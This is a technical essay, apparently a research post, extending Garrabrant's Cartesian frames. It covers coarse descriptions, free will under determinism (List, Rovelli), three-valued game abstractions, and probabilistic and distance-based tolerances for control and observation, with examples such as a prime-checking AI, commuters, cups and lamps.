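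In the frame with 32 environments, whether the number is prime is still observable even though the worlds specify whether the AI is hot or cold. Its temperature depends only on the environment and the coarse world, not on whether the AI computed the answer or guessed it. Going from the coarse model to the fine one and back therefore loses nothing, but going from the fine model to the coarse one and back loses the connection between computing and getting hot, which can't be recovered from the coarse model alone.

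We can't always insist on safe coarsenings, because nearly every act of checking leaves some trace that guessing would not. A useful coarse model has to merge some worlds within a column, and which ones depends on what the model is for. It must keep the consequences that distinguish the conditional policies of interest, such as the AI's answers or the umbrella on a sunny day, but it can drop the traces of how the agent chose them.

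### No single best level of description

The results above let us check whether every property has a natural level of description, meaning the most detailed one in which the agent can still observe it. The argument is short and is not in Garrabrant's post. For a fixed frame and property S, we consider all the descriptions in which S can be stated.

If S is observable in one of these descriptions, it is also observable in any coarser one that still distinguishes worlds in S from worlds outside it. If the agent cannot affect S, then S is observable in at least one description, the two-world one.

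But there need not be a unique finest one. Suppose each answer can produce noise as well as heat. For each kind of number, the result can then be accurate or inaccurate, hot or cold, and noisy or quiet. This gives eight possible results for primes and eight for other numbers, so there are 8 × 8 = 64 conceivable behaviours. Suppose the AI can choose any of these except being accurate, cold and quiet for both kinds of number.

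With both heat and noise in the model, one of the 64 pairings is missing, so the AI can't observe whether the number is prime. If we leave out heat, each kind of number has four results and all 4 × 4 = 16 pairings are available, so the AI can observe it. For example, the AI can be accurate and quiet for both kinds of number by running hot for primes and cold for the rest. The same is true if we leave out noise instead. But any description at least as detailed as both of these has to include heat and noise, so the AI again can't observe whether the number is prime.

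Neither trace is more responsible for the AI's failure than the other, and we can avoid the failure without dropping a whole trace. It is enough to merge the accurate, cold and quiet result for primes with any one of the other seven results for primes, or to do the same for non-primes. This gives fourteen descriptions with 15 possible worlds each. The only finer description is the full one with 16 worlds, in which the AI fails. Most of the fourteen are silly. One, for instance, merges the cold, quiet, accurate result for primes with the hot, noisy, inaccurate one and keeps all other worlds separate.

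The problem is general. Suppose that the environment alone settles S, but S is not observable in the full description. If a coarser description keeps all the detail when S holds and merges all the worlds where S fails, then S is observable in it, because the agent has nothing to choose between when S fails. S is also observable in the opposite description, which keeps all the detail only when S fails. A description at least as fine as both would have to keep everything, and S is not observable in that one. A unique finest description therefore exists only when S is already observable in the full description. These two descriptions are as empty as the one with the sunny commuter, but the example with heat and noise shows that there may be no unique finest description even when empty cases are excluded.

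### Is coarsening like the passage of time?

An agent can also gain observations by externalising an earlier decision, which means treating it as already made, as the previous section described. In a comment on *Time in Cartesian Frames*, the last post of the sequence, Garrabrant conjectured that this gain and the gain from coarsening are similar enough that one definition might cover both. In both cases, the agent cannot observe a fact when we consider the whole situation, but can observe it once we set part of the situation aside.

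A reader replied with a counterexample based on the prime-number frame. To compare the two operations within the same set of worlds, the reader replaced "cold" with "hot" in every entry instead of deleting the temperature. This has the same effect as leaving temperature out, since every entry is now hot. The reader claims that no way of externalising part of the AI's choice produces a frame equivalent to the resulting one.

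The proof compares the worlds that occur in each matrix. Externalising a decision regroups the rows and columns but keeps every world. All eight worlds occur in the original frame, so they also occur in any externalised frame. Only the four hot worlds occur in the heated frame. Equivalent frames contain the same worlds, so the heated frame cannot be equivalent to any externalised frame.

This argument is correct, but it would apply to any replacement that removes a world from the matrix, whether or not it affects observation. It leaves open whether the passage of time can make the number's primality observable, and in this example it can. Suppose the AI first decides whether to run hot, to stay cold and say "prime", or to stay cold and say "not prime". If we externalise this decision, the AI still has a choice only if it ran hot, and then it keeps all four of its hot options. The resulting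 frame therefore has four options and 3 × 2 = 6 environments. The four options cover every combination of accurate and inaccurate answers for the two kinds of number, so primality is observable. If we also assume that the AI ran hot and delete the four columns in which it stayed cold, we get exactly the heated frame.

The options that waste energy make this possible. Without them, the AI has four options, and dropping heat still makes primality observable because the four cover all the combinations of answers. But externalising now makes primality observable only when it leaves the AI nothing to decide. After we externalise part of the choice, primality is observable only if each group of options that remains open contains all the mixtures of its own members. No two rows of this smaller frame share an entry in either column, so mixing two of them always gives a row that the AI lacks, and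 each group must therefore contain a single option. This smaller example supports the reader's conclusion more strongly than the original proof does, because the two operations now differ in what they let the agent observe and not only in which worlds occur.

Garrabrant made a related suggestion in the same comments, which the counterexample does not affect. It concerns all pairs of partitions where some subagent can choose between the cells of one while observing the cells of the other. Coarsening either partition in such a pair gives another such pair. The most detailed choices the agent can make at each level of detail in its observations form a frontier, which Garrabrant thinks "looks a lot like time". Like the descriptions of the prime-number AI, this frontier can have many best points and no single best one.

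### Small worlds

Savage asked whether the best act in a small world stays best in a larger one. Garrabrant and colleagues see the small world as a coarser level of description that the agent can manage, while describing the large world may require concepts that the agent lacks. They mention that the decision theorist James Joyce approached the question by looking at how decision problems are refined. They do not claim to have answered it, but they expect Cartesian frames to help because the frames can express the same decision at several levels.

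Another of their examples shows that the results about control do not answer him either. A driver chooses between a seaside road and a highway. The highway is always fast. The seaside road is slow in the rain and has a good view only in the sun. The entries measure how much she likes each outcome.

| | rain | cloud | sun |
|---|---|---|---|
| seaside | 1 | 5 | 7 |
| highway | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Suppose a coarse model records only whether she arrives on time. The seaside road makes her late in the rain and the highway never does, so in this model the highway is at least as good in all weathers. In the detailed model, the seaside road has a higher expected value than the highway whenever sun is more than twice as likely as rain. For example, with a 60 per cent chance of sun and a 10 per cent chance of rain, the expected value is 5.8 for the seaside road and 5 for the highway. She can ensure that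 she arrives on time in both models, but with these chances the better road is the highway in the coarse model and the seaside road in the detailed one.

The snack example avoids this because the coarse model merges only worlds of equal value, so the expected values and the ranking of the options stay the same. If p merges worlds of different value, the merged world still needs a single value, and the right one may depend on which option led there.

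Observation has the same problem, because a coarse model can leave out the resources needed to find something out. If the model in the prime-number example leaves out heat, computing the answer is at least as good as every other option, assuming we want accurate answers. If the model includes heat and one number in ten is prime, saying "not prime" without computing is right nine times out of ten and uses almost no energy. Computing is right every time, so it is worth doing only if the harm from the heat is less than a tenth of the value of a right answer.

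## How can there be options to choose from in a coarse model?

Cartesian frames take an agent's options as given, which is why, as Shah noted, they do not apply directly to deterministic physical laws. Under such laws, a full description of the present state of the world allows only one future, so the agent's table has one row and one column. Yet the commuter's table, which describes the world coarsely, has one row for taking the umbrella and another for leaving it, so omitting detail must somehow create the options.

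### Two doors

Christian List (2012), in *Free will, determinism, and the possibility of doing otherwise*, argues that an agent can have more than one option in a coarse model even if the underlying physics is deterministic. His model has two levels. At the lower level, a history assigns a physical state to each moment, and the laws of physics determine which histories are possible. The laws are deterministic if any two possible histories that agree up to some moment also agree at all later times. A map σ takes each physical state to a psychological one, which describes the agent and the surroundings as a theory of human behaviour would. Many physical states share one psychological state. Applying σ at every moment turns each detailed history into a coarse one. If we treat whole histories as possible worlds, σ therefore gives us a surjective map p of the kind used in the previous sections.

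Suppose a person stands in a corridor with two doors, and only four micro-states are possible. The laws take the person through the left door from states 1 and 2, and through the right door from states 3 and 4. None of the four micro-histories branches. But if the coarse model records only that the person is in the corridor and wants to leave, all four share one coarse history up to this moment, which then splits in two. List counts an action as possible for an agent at a given time if the agent performs it in some coarse history that matches the actual one up to then. By this definition, both doors are possible even if the actual micro-state is 1.

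The branches depend on which states we merge. If the model also includes a decision that the person has already made, it separates states 1 and 2 from states 3 and 4, and the branching disappears. It also disappears if we merge the two doors and record only that the person leaves. Adding detail to this coarsest description first creates options and then removes them.

A branch is not yet an option. Suppose that the corridor's light bulb is about to fail in states 2 and 4, and that the coarse model records whether the light stays on. The coarse history now has four continuations, but the person chooses only between the doors. List mentions that one can represent a state as a pair, one part for the agent and one for the environment. Doing this with the four micro-states gives a table:

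| | bulb sound | bulb about to fail |
|---|---|---|
| nerves as in 1 and 2 | left, light | left, dark |
| nerves as in 3 and 4 | right, light | right, dark |

This is a Cartesian frame in which the door is controllable and the light is not. We could not have derived this from the branching alone, because we also had to decide which part of the micro-state belongs to the person. The table also requires every combination to be possible. If an earlier event affected both the bulb and the person's nerves, so that only states 1 and 4 could occur, two entries would be missing. We could fill them in only by ignoring the link between the person and the bulb.

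### Is this only ignorance?

A person in state 1 was always going to go left. One might object that the right-hand door seems possible only because we don't know the micro-state. In a later paper, *The Naturalistic Case for Free Will*, List calls this the most common objection to his view.

He replies in part that possibility is relative to a level. By definition, whether a coarse history branches depends only on coarse states. The micro-state determines which door the person takes, but that is determinism at the lower level, and it doesn't contradict branching at the higher one. He adds that there may be no lowest level. With Marcus Pivato, he showed that one can consistently describe an endless series of levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic.

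The point about definitions is correct, but it could be used to defend any coarse description, even a poor one. List's more important argument is that questions about what people can do should be answered at the level of our best theories of human behaviour, such as decision theory and game theory. In these theories, agents have more than one option, and adding an option that nobody takes can change the predictions. List holds that we should believe in whatever our best theories require. We believe in unemployment for this reason, although it does not appear in quantum mechanics.

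List finds support in the linguist Angelika Kratzer's account of "can", in which the word always means "can in view of" something. Brutus could have spared Caesar in view of his capacities as an agent, but if determinism is true, he could not have done so in view of the complete physical history of the world. Both statements can be true, and List thinks a judge who asks whether a murderer could have acted otherwise is asking about the murderer's capacities as an agent.

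List accepts that a deterministic theory of psychology would refute his view, because people would then have only one possible course of action at the psychological level. He considers such a theory unlikely. *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon* (Gebharter, 2019) uses a probabilistic model to argue that, given assumptions List is committed to, physical determinism already rules out doing otherwise at the psychological level.

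The dispute matters for free will and responsibility, but less for Cartesian frames. A frame needs several rows, and someone who thinks the branches only reflect ignorance can still use it to work out what the person could bring about, given the coarse description. A frame can also include options that the agent would never really take. List makes a similar distinction in discussing Martin Luther, who said that he could do no other. On List's account, Luther could have recanted, but not while staying true to his convictions.

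Branching is also common in systems that aren't agents. A pencil balanced on its tip has many possible futures in a coarse model, because the way it falls depends on details too small to see. The pencil doesn't have free will on List's account, which requires goals and intentions that cause actions as well as alternative possibilities.

### Where the coarse laws break down

In *Agency in Physics*, the physicist Carlo Rovelli (2020) arrives at a similar structure from thermodynamics. The present values of coarse variables, such as the temperature of a room, are often enough to predict their later values to a good approximation. Physicists then call the dynamics of these variables closed. Rovelli proposes that agency occurs where this approximation breaks down.

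Suppose an agent chooses among N alternatives between the times t_a and t_b. There are then N coarse histories Q₁, …, Q_N, which satisfy two conditions:

- before t_a, all of them agree;
- after t_b, at least some of them differ.

The coarse laws work well before t_a and after t_b but not in between, even though the detailed physics has no such gap. The coarse laws have this gap because many micro-histories are compatible with each coarse history, and small differences between those micro-histories can have large effects.

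On this account, an agent is any system with physical links that we leave out of the description. Compressing a gas heats it in the same way whether a person pushes a piston or the wind pushes the air down a mountainside. If we don't ask why the person or the wind pushed, either can count as the agent. When a computer plays chess, the rules in its program may account for each move. The high-level description is then closed, and the computer's choice creates no branch. Rovelli calls such a system an internal agent. He uses the term independent agent for a system whose workings are too complex for us to reconstruct, such as a human being.

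List and Rovelli describe the same mathematical situation but draw different conclusions from it. Rovelli writes that agency is always "nothing else than ignoring some physical links", while List regards coarse possibilities as no less real than the microphysics. They disagree less than these statements suggest, because Rovelli also thinks we are right to feel that the macroscopic future is open.

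Rovelli also explains why choices affect the future and not the past, which List's definition assumes. His model has a hot body, the agent, and a cooler world of N parts with equal energy. Occasionally the hot body touches one part at random and passes it a little heat Q. All the parts have the same energy before the contact, and one has more afterwards, so the coarse history has branched N ways. Picking one of N alternatives creates log₂ N bits of information, which Rovelli argues requires an increase in entropy. The increase is roughly Q/T_w − Q/T_a, where T_w is the world's temperature and T_a is the agent's. This is positive only if the agent is hotter, so there would be no choosing at equal temperatures.

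However, a hot stone that warms one of several cold stones would fit this model, and few people would say the stone had decided anything. Barzegar, Margoni and Oriti (2023), in *A minimalist account of agency in physics*, class Rovelli's notion of agency as weak and defend a stronger but still minimal one. Rovelli's model shows how physics allows coarse histories to branch towards the future, but, like List's branching, it does not specify which branches are options for an agent.

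### When an option covers several ways of acting

In the table of doors, each row settled everything about the person that affected the outcome. Ordinary options leave more open. "Grip the cup", for example, covers both a firm grip and a loose one. Suppose that a heavy china cup slips out of a loose grip and that a firm grip crushes a paper cup:

| | china cup | paper cup |
|---|---|---|
| firm grip | held | spilled |
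| loose grip | spilled | held |
| leave it | on the table | on the table |

If we merge the two grips, some entries contain more than one possible world:

| | china cup | paper cup |
|---|---|---|
| grip the cup | held or spilled | held or spilled |
| leave it | on the table | on the table |

The merged table is not a Cartesian frame, because the option and the environment no longer determine the outcome. The previous section avoided this problem by coarsening the outcomes but not the options.

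We can still find limits on what the agent can ensure. We divide the detailed options into non-empty groups, called coarse options, and the detailed environments into non-empty groups, called coarse environments. Let S be a property that the coarse model can express.

- The agent *must* be able to ensure S if there is a coarse option α such that a · e is in S for every a in α and every environment e. Every way of carrying out α works.
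- The agent *may* be able to ensure S if there is a coarse option α such that each coarse environment contains some e, and α contains some a, with a · e in S. Some way of carrying out α works in each coarse environment, and it need not be the same way each time.

What the agent can ensure in the detailed frame lies between the two. Suppose first that the agent must be able to ensure S, by means of α. Pick any a in α. Then a · e is in S for every e, so a ensures S in the detailed frame.

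Suppose that some detailed option a ensures S, and let α be a coarse option that contains a. Whichever e we pick from each coarse environment, a · e is in S. So the agent may be able to ensure S.

If the "must" condition holds, the agent can ensure the outcome. If the "may" condition fails, it can't. Otherwise, whether it can is unknown in the coarse model. In the cup example, the agent definitely can ensure that the cup stays on the table, by leaving it there, or that it doesn't, by gripping it either way. Whether the cup stays on the table is therefore controllable. But whether the agent can ensure that the cup is held is unknown. The "must" condition fails because gripping might spill the drink, but the "may" condition holds because each cup has a grip that would hold it.

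The true answer here is no, because neither grip works for both cups. But suppose another agent can feel what the cup is made of before tightening its hand. It has two more options, to use the right grip for each cup or the wrong grip for each. Both are ways of gripping the cup, so the merged table stays the same, but this agent can ensure that the cup is held. No calculation with the merged table can tell the two agents apart, so "unknown" is the best answer it allows.

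The two agents also show that the "may" condition treats the agent as able to observe its environment, even if it can't. If we don't merge environments, a property meets this condition exactly when the agent could ensure it by choosing a coarse option first and then seeing the environment before deciding how to carry that option out.

Splitting the groups further never changes a definite answer. If every way of carrying out α works, so does every way of carrying out a part of α, so a "yes" stays a "yes". A "no" also stays a "no", because if some part of α may work in every smaller coarse environment, then α may work in every larger one. We can therefore start with a very coarse model and add detail only where the answer is unknown. For the agent that can't feel the cup, separating the two grips is enough to turn "unknown" into "no".

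### Games with three answers

The method comes from software verification, where engineers want to prove that a program behaves properly whatever its users do. The program and its users are like two players in a game, which often has far too many states to check one by one. *Three-Valued Abstractions of Games* (de Alfaro, Godefroid and Jagadeesan, 2004) merges the states and keeps two kinds of move. A may-move leads from one merged state to another if at least one detailed state in the first has a move to a state in the second. A must-move requires every detailed state in the first to have such a move.

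A must-move can also lead to a set of merged states. Suppose a merged state contains s₁ and s₂, s₁ leads only to s₃, s₂ leads only to s₄, and the model keeps s₃ and s₄ apart. The player is certain to reach one of the two, though neither is certain on its own. A model that allowed only single destinations could not express this guarantee. Likewise, the entry "held or spilled" in the merged table still guarantees that the cup leaves the table.

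de Alfaro and colleagues prove that whatever holds on the "must" reading also holds on the "may" reading, which gives the three answers true, false and unknown. They also prove that refining the model can change only the unknowns. Their players take turns, however, and they note that the ideas do not directly apply when players move at once. In a Cartesian frame, the agent and the environment choose independently, so the result for frames needs its own proof, such as the short one above.

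*Agent-based Abstractions for Verifying Alternating-time Temporal Logic with Imperfect Information* (Belardinelli and Lomuscio, 2017) defines must- and may-strategies for agents that act simultaneously and see only part of the situation. In its example, a controller admits two trains to a tunnel and counts how often each has used it. The counts can grow without limit, so the system has infinitely many states. Recording only whether one count is larger than, smaller than or equal to the other leaves 162 states, and any definite answer from this smaller model also holds for the original system. This method merges states and keeps the actions unchanged, whereas the cup example merges the actions.

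### Lists of what an agent can force

Voting theory has its own version of ensurable properties. An effectivity function gives the sets of outcomes that each group of players can force. If three people choose between two candidates by majority vote, any two of them can force either result, while one person alone can force only that one of the two candidates wins. The logician Marc Pauly introduced *coalition logic*, a formal language for reasoning about these powers. *Beyond Ability* (2026) defines a group as able to enforce a set X if it has a joint strategy that leads to an outcome in X whatever everyone else does. If we treat the group's joint strategies as options and everyone else's as environments, this is Garrabrant's definition of ensurable.

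Pauly also stated conditions under which a list of powers comes from some game. For example, no group can force the impossible, and two groups with no members in common can combine their guarantees. *Completeness of Epistemic Coalition Logic with Group Knowledge* (2011) explains that these conditions are sufficient when the number of outcomes is finite, but *Model Theory and Proof Theory of Coalgebraic Predicate Logic* (2017) gives a counterexample with infinitely many outcomes.

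An effectivity function is itself a coarse description, since it records what an agent can guarantee but not the agent's options. This loses information about what the agent can observe. Suppose somebody calls heads or tails before a coin lands, and the possible worlds differ only in whether the call is right. The caller and a bystander with no say in the call have the same effectivity function, because each can ensure only that the call is either right or wrong. But whether the call is right is trivially observable for the bystander and not observable for the caller, whose choice affects it.

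With merged options, we get two lists of properties instead of one. The "must" list contains only properties that the agent can ensure, and the "may" list contains all of those and perhaps others. The "may" list can include too many properties to describe any actual game. In the cup example, the agent may be able to ensure that the cup is held, and by the same definition with the roles reversed, the environment may be able to ensure that it isn't. No actual game could give them both these abilities, because if both used them, the cup would have to be both held and not held.

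The two lists can also differ greatly. A hand can grip a cup in thousands of ways. If one clumsy way spills the drink, holding the cup is no longer on the list of things the agent must be able to do. If one lucky way works for each kind of cup, it is still on the list of things the agent may be able to do. Both conditions depend only on whether such cases exist, so neither distinguishes a grip that fails once in a thousand times from one that works once in a thousand.

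## How much failure can a definition of control or observation allow?

Cartesian frames don't specify how likely a failure is or how far the outcome is from what the agent wanted. We need at least one of these to distinguish a grip that fails once in a thousand tries from one that works once in a thousand tries. The definitions, examples and proofs below are new unless we name a source.

The 2023 forum post *Higher dimension cartesian objects and aligning tiling* extends Cartesian frames to several agents and offers one published relaxation of control, called manageability. A property is "manageable" if the agent has an option under which, in every environment, the property either holds with probability at least θ or fails with probability at least θ, given the agent's uncertainty about what the other agents will do. This is much weaker than control because the property can hold in some environments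 and fail in others. For example, the commuter would "manage" the rain by carrying an umbrella, since rain is certain in the rainy environment and certain not to occur in the sunny one. Manageability is therefore closer to being able to predict a property than to being able to change it. The post leaves the definition of observing exact.

### Control with a failure rate

Suppose we know the probability of each possible environment, and these probabilities don't depend on which option the agent picks. Let δ be the failure rate we are willing to accept.

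- S is δ-ensurable if some option makes S true with probability at least 1 − δ.
- S is δ-preventable if some option makes S false with probability at least 1 − δ.
- S is δ-controllable if it is both.

The tolerated failure rate has to be below 1/2. Otherwise a bystander watching a fair coin would count as controlling it, because under the bystander's only option the coin lands heads and tails half the time each.

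In the frame with a meteor, the commuter controls nothing in the exact sense. If the meteor has probability 0.001 and rain and sun are equally likely, taking the umbrella results in having one with probability 0.999, and leaving it at home results in not having one with probability 1. Having an umbrella is therefore 0.001-controllable. If the meteor had probability 0.9, taking the umbrella would work only one time in ten, so having an umbrella would not be controllable at any tolerance below 1/2.

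### Chance and opponents

Computer scientists had already added probabilities to a related theory. Alternating-time temporal logic is a formal language for stating what a group of agents can bring about over time, whatever everyone else does. *Probabilistic Alternating-Time Temporal Logic and Model Checking Algorithm* (Chen and Lu, 2007) extended it to games in which the players' moves determine only the probability of each next state. A group can achieve a goal with probability r if it has a strategy that succeeds with at least that probability against every strategy of the other players.

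This logic treats chance differently from opponents. If the meteor is a chance event, it stops the commuter from having an umbrella in one case in a thousand. If another player can decide to send it, the commuter can't guarantee having an umbrella with any positive probability, even if that player would almost never send it.

Chen and Lu also note that in some games a player can get arbitrarily close to the best possible probability of success without reaching it. The same can happen in a Cartesian frame with infinitely many options. If the first option fails with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and so on, then S is δ-ensurable for every δ above zero, but every option has some chance of failing.

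The definition of δ-ensurable is closer to the one in Bulling and Jamroga's *What Agents Can Probably Enforce* (2009). They consider the original logic's "all-or-nothing" standard suitable for things like space missions, but too strict when a reasonable chance of success is enough. They also see no reason to assume that everyone else will be as hostile as possible. In their version, an agent has a prediction of how the others will behave, and a strategy counts if it succeeds with probability at least p given that prediction.

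In one example, two agents each choose between two actions. The result is r if both choose their first action or both choose their second, and s otherwise. The first agent can't force either result. But if the second agent picks its second action seven times out of ten, the first agent can get r with probability 0.7 by picking its own second action, or s with probability 0.7 by picking its first, so r is called 0.3-controllable.

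*Towards Probabilistic Strategic Timed CTL* (Jamroga, Kwiatkowska and colleagues, 2026) defines such a logic for systems that run in continuous time.

### Assuming the exceptions away

Garrabrant handles the meteor by assuming that it doesn't strike, which deletes its column. This gives almost the same answer as a tolerance. If the commuter can see the weather, deleting the meteor's column restores control of four properties. A tolerance of 0.001 gives control of eight, because each of the four can include the meteor world or leave it out. For example, the commuter then counts as controlling both "I have an umbrella" and "I have an umbrella or a meteor has struck".

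In general, suppose that S becomes exactly controllable once we delete environments with a total probability of at most δ. Then S was δ-controllable before the deletion, since the same two options still work outside the deleted environments. Conversely, if S is δ-controllable, then one option ensures S and another prevents S, each except in environments with a total probability of at most δ. Deleting both sets of exceptions makes S exactly controllable and removes a total probability of at most 2δ.

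The two remedies differ more when we consider many properties at once. Suppose a hall has a thousand lamps, each with its own switch, and every evening exactly one bulb is broken, with each bulb equally likely. Whether a given lamp is lit is 0.001-controllable, but to make every lamp exactly controllable, we would have to delete all thousand environments. If the caretaker turns on every switch, each lamp lights with probability 0.999, but the probability that all of them light is zero. In the exact theory, an option that ensures each of several properties also ensures all of them together, but this can fail with tolerances because the failure rates can add up.

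An assumption also needs justification. *Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Abilities in Stochastic Multi-Agent Systems* (Jamroga, Kurpiewski and Mikulski, 2025) develops a method for checking what agents can do without examining the whole system at once. The method tests some of the agents against a simplified model of their neighbours, and requires a proof that the real neighbours behave as the model assumes. Nobody can give such a proof about meteors, but we can use a probability instead. If an assumption holds with probability 1 − η, and an option ensures S with probability 1 − δ when the assumption holds, then the option ensures S overall with probability at least (1 − η)(1 − δ), which is at least 1 − η − δ.

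### Observation with a failure rate

We can weaken observation in the same way by letting the conditional policies fail occasionally. An option a matches the policy "if S, then a₀; if not, a₁" in an environment e if a · e is in S and equals a₀ · e, or if it is outside S and equals a₁ · e. S is δ-observable if, for every a₀ and a₁, the agent has an option that matches the policy with probability at least 1 − δ.

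Suppose the commuter misreads the sky on one morning in a hundred, and the model leaves out the time spent looking. Rain is not exactly observable, since no option leads to the commuter taking an umbrella on every rainy morning and never on a sunny one. But taking the umbrella whenever it looks like rain matches that policy 99 per cent of the time. The commuter can match any other policy equally well by acting on how the sky looks, so rain is 0.01-observable.

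Coarsening affects the approximate notions in the same way as the exact ones. The coarse frame has the same environments as the detailed frame, with the same probabilities. So if both frames can express S, then S is δ-controllable in both or in neither, while δ-observation carries over from the detailed frame to the coarse one but not always in reverse.

### A limit at one third

An agent can't exactly observe what it controls. This stays true with tolerances as long as δ is below 1/3.

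Suppose that S is both δ-controllable and δ-observable. Let a₁ be an option that makes S true with probability at least 1 − δ, and a₀ one that makes S false with probability at least 1 − δ. Since S is δ-observable, there is also an option a that matches "if S, do a₀; if not, do a₁" with probability at least 1 − δ. Consider three events:

- a₁ makes S true;
- a₀ makes S false;
- a matches the policy.

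Each event fails with probability at most δ, so all three happen with probability at least 1 − 3δ. If δ is below 1/3, this probability is positive, so all three happen in some environment e. This is a contradiction, because a · e would then be in S if and only if it were outside S, as in the exact proof.

The same argument works if control and observation have different tolerances. If S is controllable with tolerance γ and observable with tolerance δ, then 2γ + δ must be at least 1. For example, an agent that controls S with tolerance 0.001 can't observe S with a tolerance below 0.998.

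The theorem also holds for games of the kind Chen and Lu describe, in which each option must reach the required probability whatever the opponents do, because we can fix any one strategy for the opponents and apply the proof to the remaining chance events.

The limit of 1/3 can't be raised. Suppose a lamp has a switch and a faulty timer. The timer may keep the lamp on, keep it off, or let the switch control it, and these three environments are equally likely.

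| | timer holds it on | timer holds it off | switch works |
|---|---|---|---|
| switch down | on | off | off |
| switch up | on | off | on |

The lamp is on with probability 2/3 when the switch is up and off with probability 2/3 when the switch is down, so whether the lamp is on is 1/3-controllable. It is also 1/3-observable, because the two options have the same result in the first two columns, so either one matches every conditional policy there.

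But the person at the switch knows nothing about the lamp. They pass the approximate test because their choice makes no difference in two cases out of three, just as a powerless bystander passes the exact test because their choice never makes a difference.

### Passing the test by luck

An agent can pass the test for δ-observation without any information about the event, even when δ is small. Suppose a house catches fire on one night in a thousand, and the owner, who has no way of detecting the fire, can either stay in bed or leave. Always staying matches the policy "if there is a fire, leave; if not, stay" with probability 0.999. The owner can match any other policy at least as often by always doing what it requires when there is no fire. So the fire is 0.001-observable to the owner.

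When the environment alone determines S, we can fix this by applying the tolerance separately to the cases where S holds and the cases where it doesn't. The owner would then have to match the policy on 99.9 per cent of nights with a fire and 99.9 per cent of nights without one. The commuter who misreads the sky one time in a hundred still passes with a tolerance of 0.01 if the misreadings are equally common in both kinds of weather.

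An agent can also meet an approximate definition of observation when its choices affect what it is supposed to observe. Suppose a thief has one attempt at a lock with a thousand equally likely combinations, and the model records only whether the lock opens. In every environment, one combination opens the lock and the others don't, so every column is mixed. The exact definition rules out observation if even one column is mixed. But the thief can match the policy "if the lock opens, a₀; if not, a₁" by choosing a₁, which fails only if a₁ is the right combination. The probability of that is 0.001, so whether the lock opens is 0.001-observable.

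A weaker version of the column test still holds. If S is δ-observable, then for any two options, the probability that the first makes S true while the second makes it false is at most δ. Otherwise, no option could come close enough to matching the policy that does the second if S holds and the first if it doesn't. This limits how often any given pair of options can differ on S, but not how often at least one pair does.

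Tolerances also add up when we combine observations. If S is δ-observable and T is δ′-observable, the earlier construction for "S or T" still works, except where one of its two steps fails. "S or T" is therefore observable with a tolerance of δ + δ′. Combining 34 facts, each observable with a tolerance of 0.01, gives a tolerance of 0.34, which is above 1/3, so the theorem no longer guarantees that the agent can't also control the combined property. If the errors tend to happen on the same occasions, the true failure rate may be much lower, but we can't determine this from the separate tolerances.

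### Observation to within a distance

A failure rate doesn't help the commuter who spends ten seconds at the window, because the delay happens every time. For this case we need a distance d between possible worlds. S is ε-observable if, for every a₀ and a₁, some option a meets two requirements in every environment e:

- if a · e is in S, then a · e is within ε of a₀ · e;
- if a · e is not in S, then a · e is within ε of a₁ · e.

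Suppose each possible world specifies the weather, whether a commuter wears a coat, and the number of seconds before the commuter leaves. The distance between two worlds is the difference in leaving time, plus an hour if the weather differs and another hour if the coat does. For any two plans a₀ and a₁, the commuter can look out of the window, then follow a₀ if it is raining and a₁ if it isn't. The result is the same as if the commuter had followed the chosen plan from the start, except that the commuter leaves ten seconds later. Rain is therefore observable to within ten seconds.

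Control doesn't need a new definition of this kind. If nobody can keep a room at exactly 20 degrees, we can ask whether someone can keep it between 19.5 and 20.5. Being in that range is an ordinary property, so the exact definition of control applies to it.

### Distances and coarse models

An agent that can observe something exactly in a coarse model can observe it approximately in the detailed model if the coarse model's cells are small. The diameter of a cell is the largest distance between any two worlds in it. Suppose that every cell has a diameter of at most ε, that the coarse model can express S, and that S is observable there. Then for any a₀ and a₁, some option a leads to the same coarse world as the option it copies. In the detailed model, the two results lie in the same cell, so they are at most ε apart, and S is ε-observable.

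The converse can fail. Suppose somebody who can't see outside sets a heater to 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and each possible world records the room temperature and whether it is raining. The distance between two worlds is the difference in temperature, plus 100 if the weather differs. Setting the heater to 20 matches every conditional policy to within one degree, including "if it rains, 21; if not, 19". So rain counts as observable to within one degree, even though the person can't see it.

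But rain is not observable in any coarse model that distinguishes rain from dry weather and whose cells have a diameter of at most one degree. Since 19 and 21 can't share a cell in such a model, there are at least two possible results when it rains and at least two when it doesn't. Observing rain would require at least four options to cover every pairing of a rainy result with a dry one, and this person has only three. They pass the distance version because 20 is close to both 19 and 21. In the coarse model, 20 can share a cell with at most one of them, so it can't substitute for both.

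The example depends on 20 being close to both 19 and 21, which are not close to each other. If closeness were transitive, all worlds within ε of one another would form a cell, and any ε-observable property that the resulting coarse model could express would be exactly observable in that model.

### When close worlds differ on the property

If ε is a limit on the distance between outcomes, an agent can both control and observe the same property, however small ε is. Suppose there is only one environment and the agent picks either −ε/2 or +ε/2. The agent controls whether the number is positive, because one option ensures that it is and the other prevents it. The two outcomes are only ε apart, so either option matches every policy to within ε, and the sign is therefore also ε-observable.

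Unlike with probabilities, making the tolerance smaller doesn't remove the problem, because the two numbers can also move closer together. We need a gap around the property instead. Suppose every world in S is more than ε away from every world outside it. Then no agent can both control S and ε-observe it, provided there is at least one environment. If an agent could do both, one of its options would have to match, to within ε, the rule "if S, do the option that prevents S; if not, do the option that ensures it". The result of that option would then be within ε of a world on the other side of the gap, which contradicts our assumption.

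Combining observations needs the same gap. Suppose S and T are both ε-observable. The exact construction for "S or T" first builds an option a₂ that copies a₀ or a₁ depending on S, then an option a₃ that copies a₂ where T fails. If each step can be off by ε, the total error can reach 2ε.

This argument assumes that if a₃'s result is within ε of a₂'s, then S holds for both results or for neither. A gap larger than ε around S guarantees this. Without such a gap, the error can be far greater than 2ε. For example, suppose there is one environment and the agent picks 0, 100 or 101. Let S be "the number is 100" and T be "the number is 101". Both are observable to within 1, because an agent that has to avoid 100 can pick 101, and one that has to avoid 101 can pick 100. "S or T" means the number isn't 0. No choice matches the policy "if the number isn't 0, pick 0; if it is, pick 100" with an error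 below 100.

The error can double even when the gap is large. Suppose the commuter takes ten seconds to check for rain by looking out of the window, and another ten to check whether it is freezing by reading a thermometer. Each fact is observable to within ten seconds. Now take the policy "if it is raining or freezing, wear a coat; if not, don't", which chooses between leaving at once with a coat and leaving at once without one. On a dry, mild day the commuter has to spend twenty seconds making both checks before leaving without a coat. No faster plan makes the right choice in every kind of weather, so "raining or freezing" is observable to within twenty seconds but no less.

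A coarse model avoids this gradual growth, but it can fail suddenly. Suppose it rounds the leaving time down to whole minutes, and there are five possible reasons to wear a coat, each of which takes ten seconds to check. The commuter can check all five in fifty seconds and still leave in the first minute, so each of the five facts, and every combination of them, is exactly observable.

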